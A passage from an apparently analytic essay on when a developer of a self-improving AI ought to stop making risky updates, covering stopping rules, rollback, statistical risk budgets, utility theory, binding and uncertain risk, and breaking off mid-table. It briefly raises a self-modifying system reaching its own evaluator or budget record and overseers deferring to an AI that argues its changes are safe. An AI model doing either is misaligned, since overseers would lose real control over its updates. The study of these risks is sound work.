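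The paper's alternative is a check that accepts a change only when it can prove the change safe. Then s is 100 percent, and the rule no longer depends on V or H. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, such a check accepted about 35 percent of safe changes, though its guarantee depended on estimates of how sensitive the model was to parameter changes. A proof also covers only the written definition of safety.

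Finally, s may fall as systems become more capable. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers an AI that does all the work of building its successor while people only approve the steps. He worries that they may stop understanding the process and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to judges deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system on a familiar task, he argues, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman one. Nobody has measured how fast s would fall. If the share of harmful updates missed starts at 10 percent and doubles each time V rises by 100, the stopping point is about 145 instead of 392.

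### Rollback after release

Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, works on the harmful updates that tests miss. If it succeeds, the developer loses L instead of V + H. Let r be the share of harmful updates for which it succeeds. Another update pays when

(1 − p)g > p[(1 − r)(V + H) + rL] + c.

Suppose H = 30, L = 5, there is no testing, and L is paid from other funds, so that V stays intact. The stopping point then rises from 19 to 415 if r is 90 percent, and to 195 if r is 80 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman's condition for adopting a technology has the same structure, because it multiplies the expected loss from a disaster by the probability that an industry cannot switch back.

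Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much reversibility can matter even over two periods. A regulator chooses how widely to adopt an AI technology that may turn out to be harmful, and full adoption in the first period reveals whether it is. Suppose the benefit is 1 per period, the damage, if there is any, is 10 per period, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything from the first period, adoption would be worthwhile up to a 10 percent probability of harm. If the regulator can withdraw a harmful technology, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 17 percent, because the first period's result protects the second. If it can't, immediate full adoption is best only below about 5.5 percent. (The formula for the reversible case in the January 2024 draft has a minus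 sign where the payoff requires a plus, so the 17 percent comes from the payoff itself.)

A developer has to notice the harm before rolling back an update, and the checks that trigger a rollback may test for something else. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system that rewrites its own harness, which consists of the prompts, code and tools around a language model. A user must approve each change, and the system can restore the old version if the new one fails a health check. A new version could pass that check and still do worse on tasks the old one handled well.

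The later the developer notices harm, the more progress they lose by undoing it. If ten later successes depend on the faulty update, restoring the last good version removes those ten gains too. The fault may also lie in the update process. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes changes that merely persist from those that alter how a system generates, evaluates or admits future updates. After a bad change to the approval procedure, the developer has reason to doubt every update approved since.

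Some harm has already spread beyond the AI system by the time anyone notices it. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) notes that a backup may restore lost data, but the effects of surveillance may be permanent. People's habits can be just as hard to restore. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools have adopted language models, it may be impossible to withdraw them even if they turn out to harm learning. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a mechanism that could produce this result. People who rely on AI lose skill and others imitate whoever is doing well, so temporarily low prices can leave a population dependent on AI even after prices rise again. The developer can still restore the old model, but users will have lost some of the skills they had before the new one.

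Rollback also still needs engineering work. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists clear rollback rules as future work for harnesses that modify themselves, along with canary deployment, which means releasing a change to a small share of users first.

### Risk budgets for self-modifying systems

Under the stopping rule, the gains and losses determine the cumulative risk. With a *risk budget*, the developer instead fixes the acceptable total risk in advance and gives each attempted update a share. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a method. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely available for learning systems, so Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence instead.

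Suppose the budget is 5 percent. The system proposes a change, perhaps after trying several on development data, and then freezes both the candidate and the current version. Before looking at any new evidence, it sets aside part of the budget for this attempt. Under one schedule, attempt k gets 5 percent divided by k(k + 1), which is 2.5 percent for the first attempt, 0.83 percent for the second and 0.045 percent for the tenth. These shares never total more than 5 percent, however many attempts there are.

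Both versions then run on the same freshly drawn examples. One way to judge the results is as a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and a fraction of it is bet on each example. The bet wins if the candidate scores higher than the current version and loses if it scores lower. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The first candidate is accepted if the stake reaches 40. The second needs 120 and the tenth 2,200. The system may check the stake at any time without weakening the guarantee, but it has to count every attempt, including the failed ones.

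The probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most the sum of the shares, so it stays below 5 percent over the whole series. This holds even if the attempts aren't independent, for example when later proposals depend on earlier results. But the evaluator, the test data and the record of shares used must be out of the system's reach.

The drawback is that real improvements become harder to accept. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, the test had a 29 percent chance of accepting a candidate with a modest real advantage at a fixed 5 percent level. At the tenth attempt's level, the chance fell to 4.6 percent, and no test at that level could have exceeded 14.6 percent with the same 512 observations. More data would help, but halving the size of the improvement roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. So c rises as gains shrink, which can end a series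 even when all harm is recoverable. Cai and colleagues find a related limit near the maximum score, where the remaining gains are too small for their validation rule to confirm.

In experiments, the risk budget had mixed benefits over simpler tests. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated series of 40 rounds on a numerical problem. Accepting every change that passed a quick first screen let in at least one non-improving change in 76.5 percent of the series. The risk budget let in none and ended with a slightly higher score, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5 percent test on each candidate also let in none, and it used fewer comparisons than the risk budget. In a second set of simulations, the budget let in fewer non-improving changes than the plain test, but almost all the changes it additionally kept out had no effect, and its final results were worse.

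*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes limiting the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad, instead of the chance of accepting any. The paper compares the approaches on six combinations of language model and task. Two versions of the risk-budget method, which used different tests from the betting version, accepted a total of three updates across all runs. Under a rule that kept every change that scored higher, about 46 percent of accepted updates were no improvement, compared with 3 percent under the new method. Yet the average final gains were close, at 23.6 points for that rule and 24.8 for the new method.

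The model would predict that small difference for recoverable harm, where a bad update loses a few points and a later one can regain them. Limiting the share of bad updates is a sensible aim in that case. When harm is ruinous, the share hardly matters because a single bad update ends the series, so the developer needs to limit the chance of accepting even one.

Wu and colleagues' method provides such a limit for the chance of accepting an update that fails to improve an average score, but they state that it does not bound catastrophic losses. An update could raise the average on every test set and still carry a small chance of destroying V + H. To limit the chance of ruin, a developer would need a test that can detect ruinous updates before release.

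## When expected value never says stop, and the case for more caution

With constant or diminishing gains, the developer stops because V eventually becomes too large to risk for one more gain. That may never happen if the gains grow as fast as V. Gains could grow this fast if each version helps build the next, so that a system worth twice as much also brings improvements worth twice as much.

### Gains in proportion to V

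Suppose each successful update multiplies V by 1 + r, while H and c are zero. A developer that makes one more update and then stops has a probability of 1 − p of ending up with (1 + r)V, and otherwise has nothing. The update pays when

(1 − p)(1 + r)V > V.

Dividing both sides by V leaves

(1 − p)(1 + r) > 1.

V cancels out of the condition, so the answer is the same before the first update as after the thousandth. The condition holds when r is greater than p/(1 − p), which is just over 2 percent if p is 2 percent. A developer should keep updating indefinitely if each update adds more than that, and should not start if each adds less.

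If r is 5 percent, (1 − p)(1 + r) is 0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029, so adding one more update to any plan raises the plan's expected value by 2.9 percent. The table shows the results for a developer that starts with V at 1.

| Updates planned | Probability that all succeed | V if they all succeed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 36% | 11.5 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 13% | 131 | 17.4 |
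| 200 | 1.8% | about 17,300 | 304 |
| 500 | 0.004% | about 39 billion | 1.6 million |

A plan for 200 updates has an expected value about 300 times the starting value, but the developer has less than a 2 percent chance of keeping anything. The expected value is high only because the payoff is very large in the rare case where the developer gets through all 200 updates without losing everything. From the 35th update onward, the developer is more likely than not to have lost everything.

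A large H does not solve the problem, because a long enough series of updates outweighs it. If ruin means losing V + H, the next update is worthwhile only when V is above pH/((1 − p)r − p), which is about 0.69H in this example. This reverses the rule for constant gains, where the developer should continue only while V is below some level. If H is 10 and V starts at 1, a developer looking one step ahead would not begin, but one looking further ahead would find that a plan for 77 updates has a higher expected value than doing nothing, even though it has a 79 percent chance of ending in ruin. The exception is an H that grows along with V. If H is always more than about 1.45 times V, no update is worthwhile.

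Growth at a constant percentage cannot go on forever in practice, and a developer whose growth slows will eventually have a reason to stop, but it may come very late. Suppose the first update adds 5 percent and each later percentage gain is 99 percent of the one before. The developer then stops after 90 updates, when the next one would add less than about 2 percent. The cumulative risk by then is 84 percent, compared with the 63 percent that the developer accepts when every update adds the same fixed amount.

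### Why the rule leads to certain ruin

As with constant gains, a developer that always continues is certain to lose everything, but here every decision to continue passes the expected-value test.

Each test favours making one more update and then stopping, but after that update succeeds, the same test favours another. The developer therefore keeps postponing the stop, even though it must stop to get the payoff that justified each update.

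*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* mentions problems in which the one-step look-ahead rule always favours continuing. They count as monotone because the rule never leads to a decision to stop, so it has none to reverse. Yet the rule is the worst one available, since a person who follows it will "continue forever and receive nothing". Its advice to continue is reliable only if an optimal rule exists, and with proportional gains there is none. Adding one more update to any finite plan raises its expected value, but a plan that never ends is worth nothing.

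If the number of updates is limited, there is again a best plan, which is to make all of them. A developer that could make at most 200 updates would maximise expected value by making all 200, with a 98 percent chance of ruin. So the problem arises even when the series is finite. Either the developer is measuring value wrongly, or something is wrong with maximising expected value one step at a time.

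### When larger gains count for less

Doubling a company's revenue or a country's income doesn't necessarily make the outcome twice as good. Economists describe this with a *utility function*, which gives each amount a number for how good it is, and they compare choices by expected utility. Under logarithmic utility, every 5 percent rise adds the same utility, whether V goes from 100 to 105 or from 1,000 to 1,050.

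Logarithmic utility therefore turns proportional gains into constant ones. If ruin counts as no worse than going back to the start, the developer in the example stops after 49 updates, when V has grown about elevenfold and the cumulative risk of ruin is again 63 percent.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses utility functions to ask how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but could cause human extinction. Let x be consumption per person, a its annual growth rate while the AI is running, and q the annual risk of extinction. (These letters replace the paper's, which mean other things in the update model.) After T years of use, consumption has grown from its starting level x₀ to x₀eᵃᵀ, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−qT). Jones simplifies the model by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors consume x every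 year from then on.

If extinction has a utility of zero, the society should choose T to maximise

e^(−qT) × u(x).

The best T comes from comparing the benefit and the cost of running the AI slightly longer. Consumption rises at a rate of ax, and each extra unit is worth u′(x), the marginal utility of consumption. The risk rises at a rate of q, and extinction would cost u(x). So the society should continue while

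a × x × u′(x) > q × u(x).

Dividing both sides by q × x × u′(x) gives

a/q > u(x)/(x × u′(x)).

The right side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The society should run the AI until that value rises to the ratio of the growth rate to the risk rate. The size of the population and the weight given to future years do not affect when to stop, because they change the benefit and the cost by the same factor.

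If utility is proportional to consumption, the right side is always 1. The society then runs the AI forever whenever growth exceeds risk, which repeats the never-stop result. Under the paper's other utility functions, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so a stopping point can exist.

### What the growth model recommends

Jones values a year of life in the United States at roughly $250,000, about six times annual consumption of roughly $40,000. He assumes the AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and tries extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent a year, figures he describes as "completely made up". The ratio of growth to risk is then 10 or 5. In the table, risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, with 1 meaning logarithmic utility.

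| Risk aversion | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk | Years of use at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

With an annual risk of 2 percent, the society should shut the AI down immediately in all three cases, because a year of life is already worth six years of consumption and the ratio is only 5. With a risk of 1 percent, it can wait until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Under logarithmic utility, consumption must rise 55-fold to reach that point, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. With risk aversion of 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57 percent.

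Under logarithmic utility, doubling the annual risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the recommendation from 40 years of use, with a one-in-three chance of extinction, to immediate shutdown. With growth at 10 percent, the recommended number of years is 1/q − 60, where q is the annual risk. That gives 20 years at a risk of 1.25 percent, under 7 years at 1.5 percent and none from about 1.67 percent upward. A society that knew only that the risk was between 1 and 2 percent would get almost no guidance from this version of the model.

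This formula closely resembles the stopping point for constant gains, which was 49 − H when p was 2 percent. Here, the value of people's lives today takes the place of H and equals that of 60 years of AI-driven growth. As with constant gains, a safer AI need not mean a safer future. If the annual risk fell to 0.1 percent, the society would run the AI for 940 years and accept a total risk of about 61 percent.

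With risk aversion above 1, utility has an upper limit. If risk aversion is 2, life at today's consumption has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. In a second model, society decides once whether to introduce the AI, which carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Here are the highest risks society should accept, depending on what the AI offers.

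| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth, because utility is already close to its limit. If risk aversion is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature focuses on values above 1.

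The case for caution is much weaker if the AI also lengthens lives. If it halves the annual death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, and a society with risk aversion of 2 should accept a 29 percent risk of extinction instead of 4.9 percent. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and they are in the same units as the years that extinction would destroy.

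Giving more weight to the future strengthens this exception. In one calculation, where the AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent even with risk aversion of 3. This is partly because the model keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives also make the population grow faster. But in a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting of the future, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. So even if the value of consumption has an upper limit, very large gambles can be justified when the value of additional years of life has no similar limit.

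All these results set the utility of extinction at zero, so they also depend on how much higher the utility of life today is. Jones derives that difference from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying, so a 10 percent chance of human extinction counts the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. A fairly small adjustment for this changes the most permissive result. With logarithmic utility and an annual risk of 1 percent, the society should not run the AI at all if extinction is at least 1.67 times as bad as the individual deaths added together.

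People may also disagree about when to stop because their circumstances differ. Extra consumption is worth more to a poor person, who may reasonably accept a risk that a rich person would refuse.

### Recklessness, timidity or inconsistent rankings

With logarithmic utility, we would eventually stop a series in which V grows by 5 percent per update, but not one in which the logarithm of V grows by 5 percent per update. Utility needs an upper limit to rule out every series of this kind. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why accepting such a limit is also difficult.

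In their main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9 percent. The next ticket gives 100 years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, with less than one chance in 10²¹ that it works, and dies that night.

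This is the update series with a p of 0.1 percent and gains of 900 percent. The person learns only at the end whether the ticket works, while the developer learns the result of each update immediately. This difference doesn't change the calculation, because a developer that has lost everything has no more decisions to make.

Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a guaranteed benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. A *timid* theory sometimes allows refusing an arbitrarily large increase in a benefit to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. A *non-transitive* theory may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

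The argument starts with a guaranteed benefit. If the theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the benefit makes up for any slight reduction in its probability. A finite number of such reductions can bring the probability as close to zero as anyone likes. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the final gamble above the guaranteed benefit, which makes it reckless.

A developer that turns down a 5 percent gain because of a 2 percent risk is timid in this sense only if no gain, however large, could persuade it to take that risk. The choice between the three features therefore matters most when the possible benefits of AI have no obvious limit, as with the number of good lives in the future.

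Maximising expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit, and the table for 5 percent growth gives a mild example. The result is stranger if a developer could somehow keep whatever V had reached just before the first ruinous update. More than half the time the developer would get no more than about 5.3, yet the expected value would be infinite. The St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with a probability of one half, 4 with a probability of one quarter, 8 with a probability of one eighth, and so on, also has infinite expected value. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore exchange any amount they won for another try.

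Recklessness also implies that any chance of an infinite benefit is better than any certain finite one. Beckstead and Thomas describe a future civilisation that can either build an extremely good society or search for a way to produce infinite value, though it is almost sure that no such way exists. If it were reckless, it would probably put nearly everything into the search and continue until it was certain that there was nothing to find.

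Timidity avoids these results but has its own problems. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is close to the maximum possible value, and two gambles depend on the same coin toss. On heads, the first gives 10 billion years of happy life and the second gives 10⁸⁰ years. On tails, the first gives an hour of misery and the second gives an hour and one second. Under a theory with an upper limit on value, the first gamble may be better, because the extra second of misery matters more than the additional years of happy life.

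An upper limit on value can also make a decision depend on things it cannot affect. If a great deal of good has already happened in distant galaxies, total value may be so close to the limit that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would hardly count as an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas consider this implausible. A developer could avoid the problem by applying the limit only to value produced by its own project, but it would then need to explain why that value matters differently from other value.

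Giving up transitivity would allow a developer to say that 51 updates are better than 50, 52 better than 51, and so on up to 500, but that 500 are worse than none. That matches many people's intuitions about the series, but it doesn't provide a stopping point, because for every plan there is another that the developer prefers. Beckstead and Thomas leave this option mostly unexplored, though they think their arguments could reasonably make people more confident in it.

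Being unsure which theory is right may not prevent recklessness either. Suppose a developer gives some probability to a reckless theory and the rest to a timid one, and combines them by expected utility. If it also prefers an option whenever one theory ranks it higher and the other doesn't rank it lower, then its preferences must be reckless. An unlimited utility function remains unlimited when added to a limited one, no matter how little weight it gets. One way around this is to act only on the theory that seems most likely.

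### Changing how probabilities count

A developer could also keep an unlimited scale of value but treat probabilities differently. In Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* theory, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss, a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. For example, such a person might replace the probability of success with its square, so a 50 percent chance counts as 25 percent.

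In the series with 5 percent growth, each additional update would then multiply the value of a plan by 0.98² × 1.05 = 1.008. Because this is still above 1, the developer would still favour ever longer plans. If the developer cubed 0.98 instead, the factor would be 0.988 and the developer would never start. More caution of this kind changes which series the developer enters, but it does not create a stopping point within a series. In general, the theory remains reckless unless utility has an upper limit.

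Another suggestion is to ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas formulate a workable version in which a gamble's best and worst outcomes count only as tie-breakers if their probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, this rule would end the series only after more than 500 updates, when the probability of ruin is over 99.99 percent. It also leads to extreme timidity near the threshold, where a chance slightly above 1 in 100,000 of creating one good life would be at least as good as a chance slightly below it of creating 10⁸⁰ such lives.

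The threshold can also make a developer less careful, because it applies to bad outcomes too. A developer that judges each update separately will ignore a 1 in 200,000 risk of ruin every time, even though the cumulative risk over 200,000 updates is about 63 percent.

### Committing to a plan in advance

If the problem comes from deciding one step at a time, the developer might do better by choosing the number of updates at the start and making sure it cannot change that number later. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) examine this idea in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, using a puzzle they call Satan's Apple.

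Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may eat every piece she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. She values staying more than any amount of apple. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any one piece leaves her better off, since one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. If she follows this reasoning for every piece, she takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

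If Eve can *bind* herself, that is, make a plan she cannot abandon, she can take a million pieces and then stop. No plan is best, because a million and one pieces would be better still, but many plans are good. If she cannot bind herself, merely intending to stop after a million pieces does not help, because the next piece will still be worth taking when she gets there.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to take every piece if she is sure her present choice has no influence on her later ones. They think she makes no mistake in reasoning and loses the Garden because she cannot bind herself. To make this easier to accept, they imagine a separate adviser for each piece. The adviser for piece 37 cannot influence the other advisers, so he should recommend taking that piece. Successive managers of an AI company could be in a similar position if each decided on a single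 update and none could bind the next.

The commitment also has to be extremely reliable. If Eve had even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, independently of the others, she would almost surely end up taking infinitely many pieces.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, disputes this defence of step-by-step reasoning, arguing that it has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory. He rejects the idea that a decision rule is blameless if it leads to disaster only for people who cannot bind themselves. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls the general pattern a *discontinuity at infinity*: a sequence of apparently sensible choices gives better and better results, but making all of them gives a far worse one. People in this position are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave them worse off.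 Being open to a money pump is normally a sign of non-transitive preferences, but these people's preferences have no obvious fault.

Binding helps the developer less than it helps Eve. She loses nothing as long as she stops eventually, so a plan with a very large number of pieces is excellent for her. The developer takes a risk with every update, and a plan for 500 updates leads almost certainly to ruin. If it still judges plans by expected value, binding only lets it commit to a longer series, since 501 updates always look better than 500. Binding prevents the developer from going on forever, but the developer needs some other criterion to choose the number of updates.

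An upper limit on utility could provide that criterion, but Arntzenius and colleagues are reluctant to say that rationality requires one. They give the example of Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the possible extension were long enough. His preferences seem consistent, but no utility function with an upper limit can represent them.

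### A cap on cumulative risk

A more direct approach is to limit the probability of ruin over the whole series. The developer picks a maximum cumulative risk, such as 10 percent, and plans as many updates as that limit allows. If p is 2 percent, it can make five updates, because the risk is 9.6 percent after five and 11.4 percent after six. The earlier risk budget worked similarly but limited the chance of accepting an update that brings no improvement, which is usually much less serious than ruin.

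The table compares a 10 percent cap with the expected-value rule for the three kinds of gains, with p at 2 percent and H and c at zero.

| Gains from successful updates | Updates under the expected-value rule | Cumulative risk | Expected value | Expected value with a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each time | 49 | 63% | 18.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 at first, then 90% of the previous gain | 17 | 29% | 59.1 | 37.0 |
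| 5% of V, starting with V at 1 | no limit | approaches 100% | no limit | 1.15 |

With constant gains, the cap reduces expected value by three quarters. With diminishing gains, it reduces expected value by a little over a third, because the first five updates bring the largest improvements. A 30 percent cap would not reduce it at all in that case, because the expected-value rule already stops at 29 percent. With proportional gains, only the cap provides a stopping point.

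The cap doesn't depend on how much an update could achieve. Once the developer has used up its 10 percent, it must refuse an update with a 2 percent risk even if success would multiply V by a million. This is a form of timidity, and it has the same basic difficulty as the threshold for small probabilities. An increase in risk from 9.9 to 10.1 percent rules out a plan, while an increase from 5 to 9 percent makes no difference. The cap would also allow the developer to use all its permitted risk on five trivial improvements, so the developer still needs to compare gains when choosing updates.

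A cap can be less cautious than the expected-value rule, despite its purpose. If H is 100 and gains are constant at 1, the expected-value rule permits no updates, but the cap still permits five, which would reduce expected value by about 5. A developer concerned about harm outside the project would therefore have to use both rules and stop at whichever limit it reached first. With constant gains, the expected-value rule would also set the limit at five updates if H were 44. Someone who finds a 10 percent cap reasonable may simply think ruin would destroy much more than V.

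A cap also requires the developer to count risks it has already survived. Another developer that bought the system after five successes could apply the same cap and make five more updates. To the original developer, refusing the sixth update can look like a mistake, because the earlier risks can no longer hurt it.

The argument for counting earlier updates is that the limit applies to the whole plan. People who agreed to a 10 percent chance of losing everything did not agree to a new 10 percent chance after each run of successes. If the developer restarts the count every five updates, its chance of surviving 40 rounds, or 200 updates, is under 2 percent. A cap therefore works only if the developer, or someone with authority over it, can keep to the original limit when the next update looks worthwhile.

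Even then, the cap limits only the risk the developer has estimated. If p is really 4 percent instead of 2, the same five updates have an 18 percent chance of ruin.

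## The probability that the next update is harmful

Most of the stopping points so far depend on the developer knowing p and on p staying the same throughout the series. A real developer has to estimate p, and the next update may be safer or more dangerous than the last. Both complications can move the stopping point a long way.

### When p rises or falls in a known way

Suppose the developer knows in advance how risky each update will be. Every gain is 1, H and c are zero, and pₙ is the probability that update n is ruinous if the series gets that far. Before update n the developer holds V = n − 1, so the update pays when

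1 − pₙ > pₙ(n − 1),

which simplifies to

n × pₙ < 1.

With p at a constant 2 percent, this holds up to the 49th update, as before.

Suppose p starts at 0.1 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each update. The 31st update has a 3.1 percent risk and is still worth making, because 31 × 0.031 is 0.96, which is below 1. At the 32nd update, the product rises above 1, to 1.02. The developer stops after 31 updates, with an expected value of 18.8 and a cumulative risk of about 39 percent.

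That risk is well below the 63 percent of the constant case because the rule depends only on the risk of the next update, which is now higher than that of any earlier update. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* converts a cumulative hazard of x into a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ˣ. With constant p, the risks of the updates add up to about 1 by the stopping point, which gives 63 percent. When p rises in proportion to n, they add up to about one half, however fast the rise, so the probability is 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39 percent. If p instead rises with the square of n, starting from 0.01 percent, the developer stops after 21 updates with a cumulative risk of 29 percent.

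A developer that overlooks the rise in p loses these benefits. At the 20th update p is 2 percent, and a developer that assumed it would stay there would stop only after 49 updates. Its cumulative risk would be 71 percent and its expected value 14.1.

The one-step look-ahead rule remains optimal when p rises, since each success raises both the amount at stake and the chance of losing it. An exercise in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes a burglar whose risk of arrest grows with his haul, and compares him to a player of vingt-et-un, who is more likely to go over 21 the higher the total is. The rule is optimal for the burglar even if additional money matters less to him as he gets richer.

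The one-step rule can fail when p falls. Suppose V is 10 and each successful update adds 1. The next update moves the system to a new kind of training, with a 30 percent chance of ruin. If it succeeds, the developer can make 100 more updates with no risk. Making only the dangerous update has an expected value of 0.7 × 11 = 7.7, which is less than the current 10, so a developer following the one-step rule stops. Making all 101 updates has an expected value of 0.7 × 111 = 77.7. Four safe updates after the dangerous one would be enough to justify it.

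Many arguments for taking one large risk now have this form, and they depend heavily on the claim that later updates will be safe. If each later update carried a 2 percent risk, the best plan that includes the dangerous update would be worth 15.9, still more than 10. At 5 percent it would be worth 8.8, and the developer should stop where it is. The choice also depends on H. With 100 perfectly safe updates to follow, the gamble is better than stopping only if H is below about 226.

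The rule still holds when p falls more gradually, provided that n × pₙ never drops below 1 after reaching it. If p falls more slowly than 1/n, the growth of V outweighs the growing safety of the updates, so a developer that has reason to stop will not later have reason to resume.

### An unknown threshold

A changing p can equivalently be described as an unknown threshold of capability beyond which the system causes a disaster, and many people find this description more natural for AI. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so the developer has only a probability for each possible location. The risk of update n is then the probability that the threshold lies at step n, divided by the probability that it lies at step n or later.

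Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next 100 steps. The first step has a 1 percent chance of crossing it. After 49 successes, 51 possible locations remain, so the 50th step has a risk of one in 51, or about 2 percent. After 90 successes, the risk is 10 percent. The developer should stop after 50 steps, with an expected value of 25 and an even chance of ruin. A constant p also corresponds to a threshold, but one with no upper limit on its location, and surviving a step doesn't change how far away it is likely to be.

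If there is a 50 percent chance that no threshold exists, and otherwise it is equally likely to be at any of the 100 steps, the best plan is instead to take all 100 steps. A developer that survives them knows that no threshold exists and can safely continue. The cumulative risk is again 50 percent.

Environmental economists have studied such thresholds for decades. For example, a forest can turn into savanna once fire and grazing outpace its regrowth. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) analyses someone who draws on a resource that will collapse if it falls below an unknown level. They risk crossing this tipping point, and learn more about where it is, only when reserves reach a new low.

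For AI, the counterpart of a new low is a new high in capability. If the threshold picture is right, retraining a model to a level that earlier models have already reached adds no risk of this kind, but it also gives no information about higher levels. If crossing the threshold is ruinous, approaching it in small steps helps only if there are warning signs short of ruin. Without them, fifty small steps have the same total risk as a single jump of the same length, because each step is planned on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, so their success gives no reason to change the plan.

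There may also be a delay between crossing the threshold and seeing the result. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, model experiments in which reaching an untried level may trigger a catastrophe after a random delay. A catastrophe may therefore have been triggered before any harm is visible, and stopping does not prevent it. In their model it can be best to stop experimenting and resume later. If the harm from an AI update typically took ten further updates to appear, a developer with 49 apparent successes would have solid evidence about only the first 39. Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, consider a threshold that makes a catastrophe more likely but not certain once it is crossed, so a period without disaster doesn't show that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

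### Learning p from the record

The developer usually does not know p, even if p is the same for every update, and has to estimate it from how earlier updates turned out. When harm is ruinous, every developer still in operation has a clean record, so a clean record may seem uninformative about p.

The probability that the next update is harmful can fall as a developer survives more updates, because developers with dangerous methods are less likely to still be operating. Imagine 1,000 developers, half whose updates carry no risk and half whose updates each have a 4 percent chance of causing ruin. No developer knows which group it is in, so each faces a 2 percent chance of ruin from its first update, given what it knows. After 49 updates, all 500 of the safe developers remain, but only about 68 of the others. A surviving developer therefore has a 12 percent chance of being in the dangerous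 group, and its next update has about a 0.5 percent chance of causing ruin.

A *Beta prior* is a convenient way to represent uncertainty over all possible values of p. A developer with a Beta(a, b) prior estimates p as if it had already seen a + b updates, a of them ruinous and b safe, so its first estimate is a/(a + b). After n more safe updates, the estimate is a/(a + b + n).

With a Beta(2, 98) prior, the developer's initial estimate of the probability of harm is 2 percent, as in the running example. After 49 clean updates the estimate is 2/149, or 1.3 percent, and the expected gain from another update still exceeds the expected loss. The developer reaches the stopping point at V = 98, where the estimate is 2/198, or one in 99, and the expected gain and expected loss from another update are both 98/99.

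A developer that knows p is 2 percent stops after 49 updates, so uncertainty alone doubles the length of the series. The probability of surviving all 98 updates is about 25 percent, compared with 14 percent if p were known to be 2 percent. It is higher under uncertainty because the low values of p that the developer considers possible raise the chance of a long run of successes by more than the high values reduce it.

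The result depends on how firmly the developer holds its first estimate. All the priors in this table have a mean of 2 percent.

| Belief about p | Updates before stopping | Cumulative risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 2% | 49 | 63% | 18.2 |
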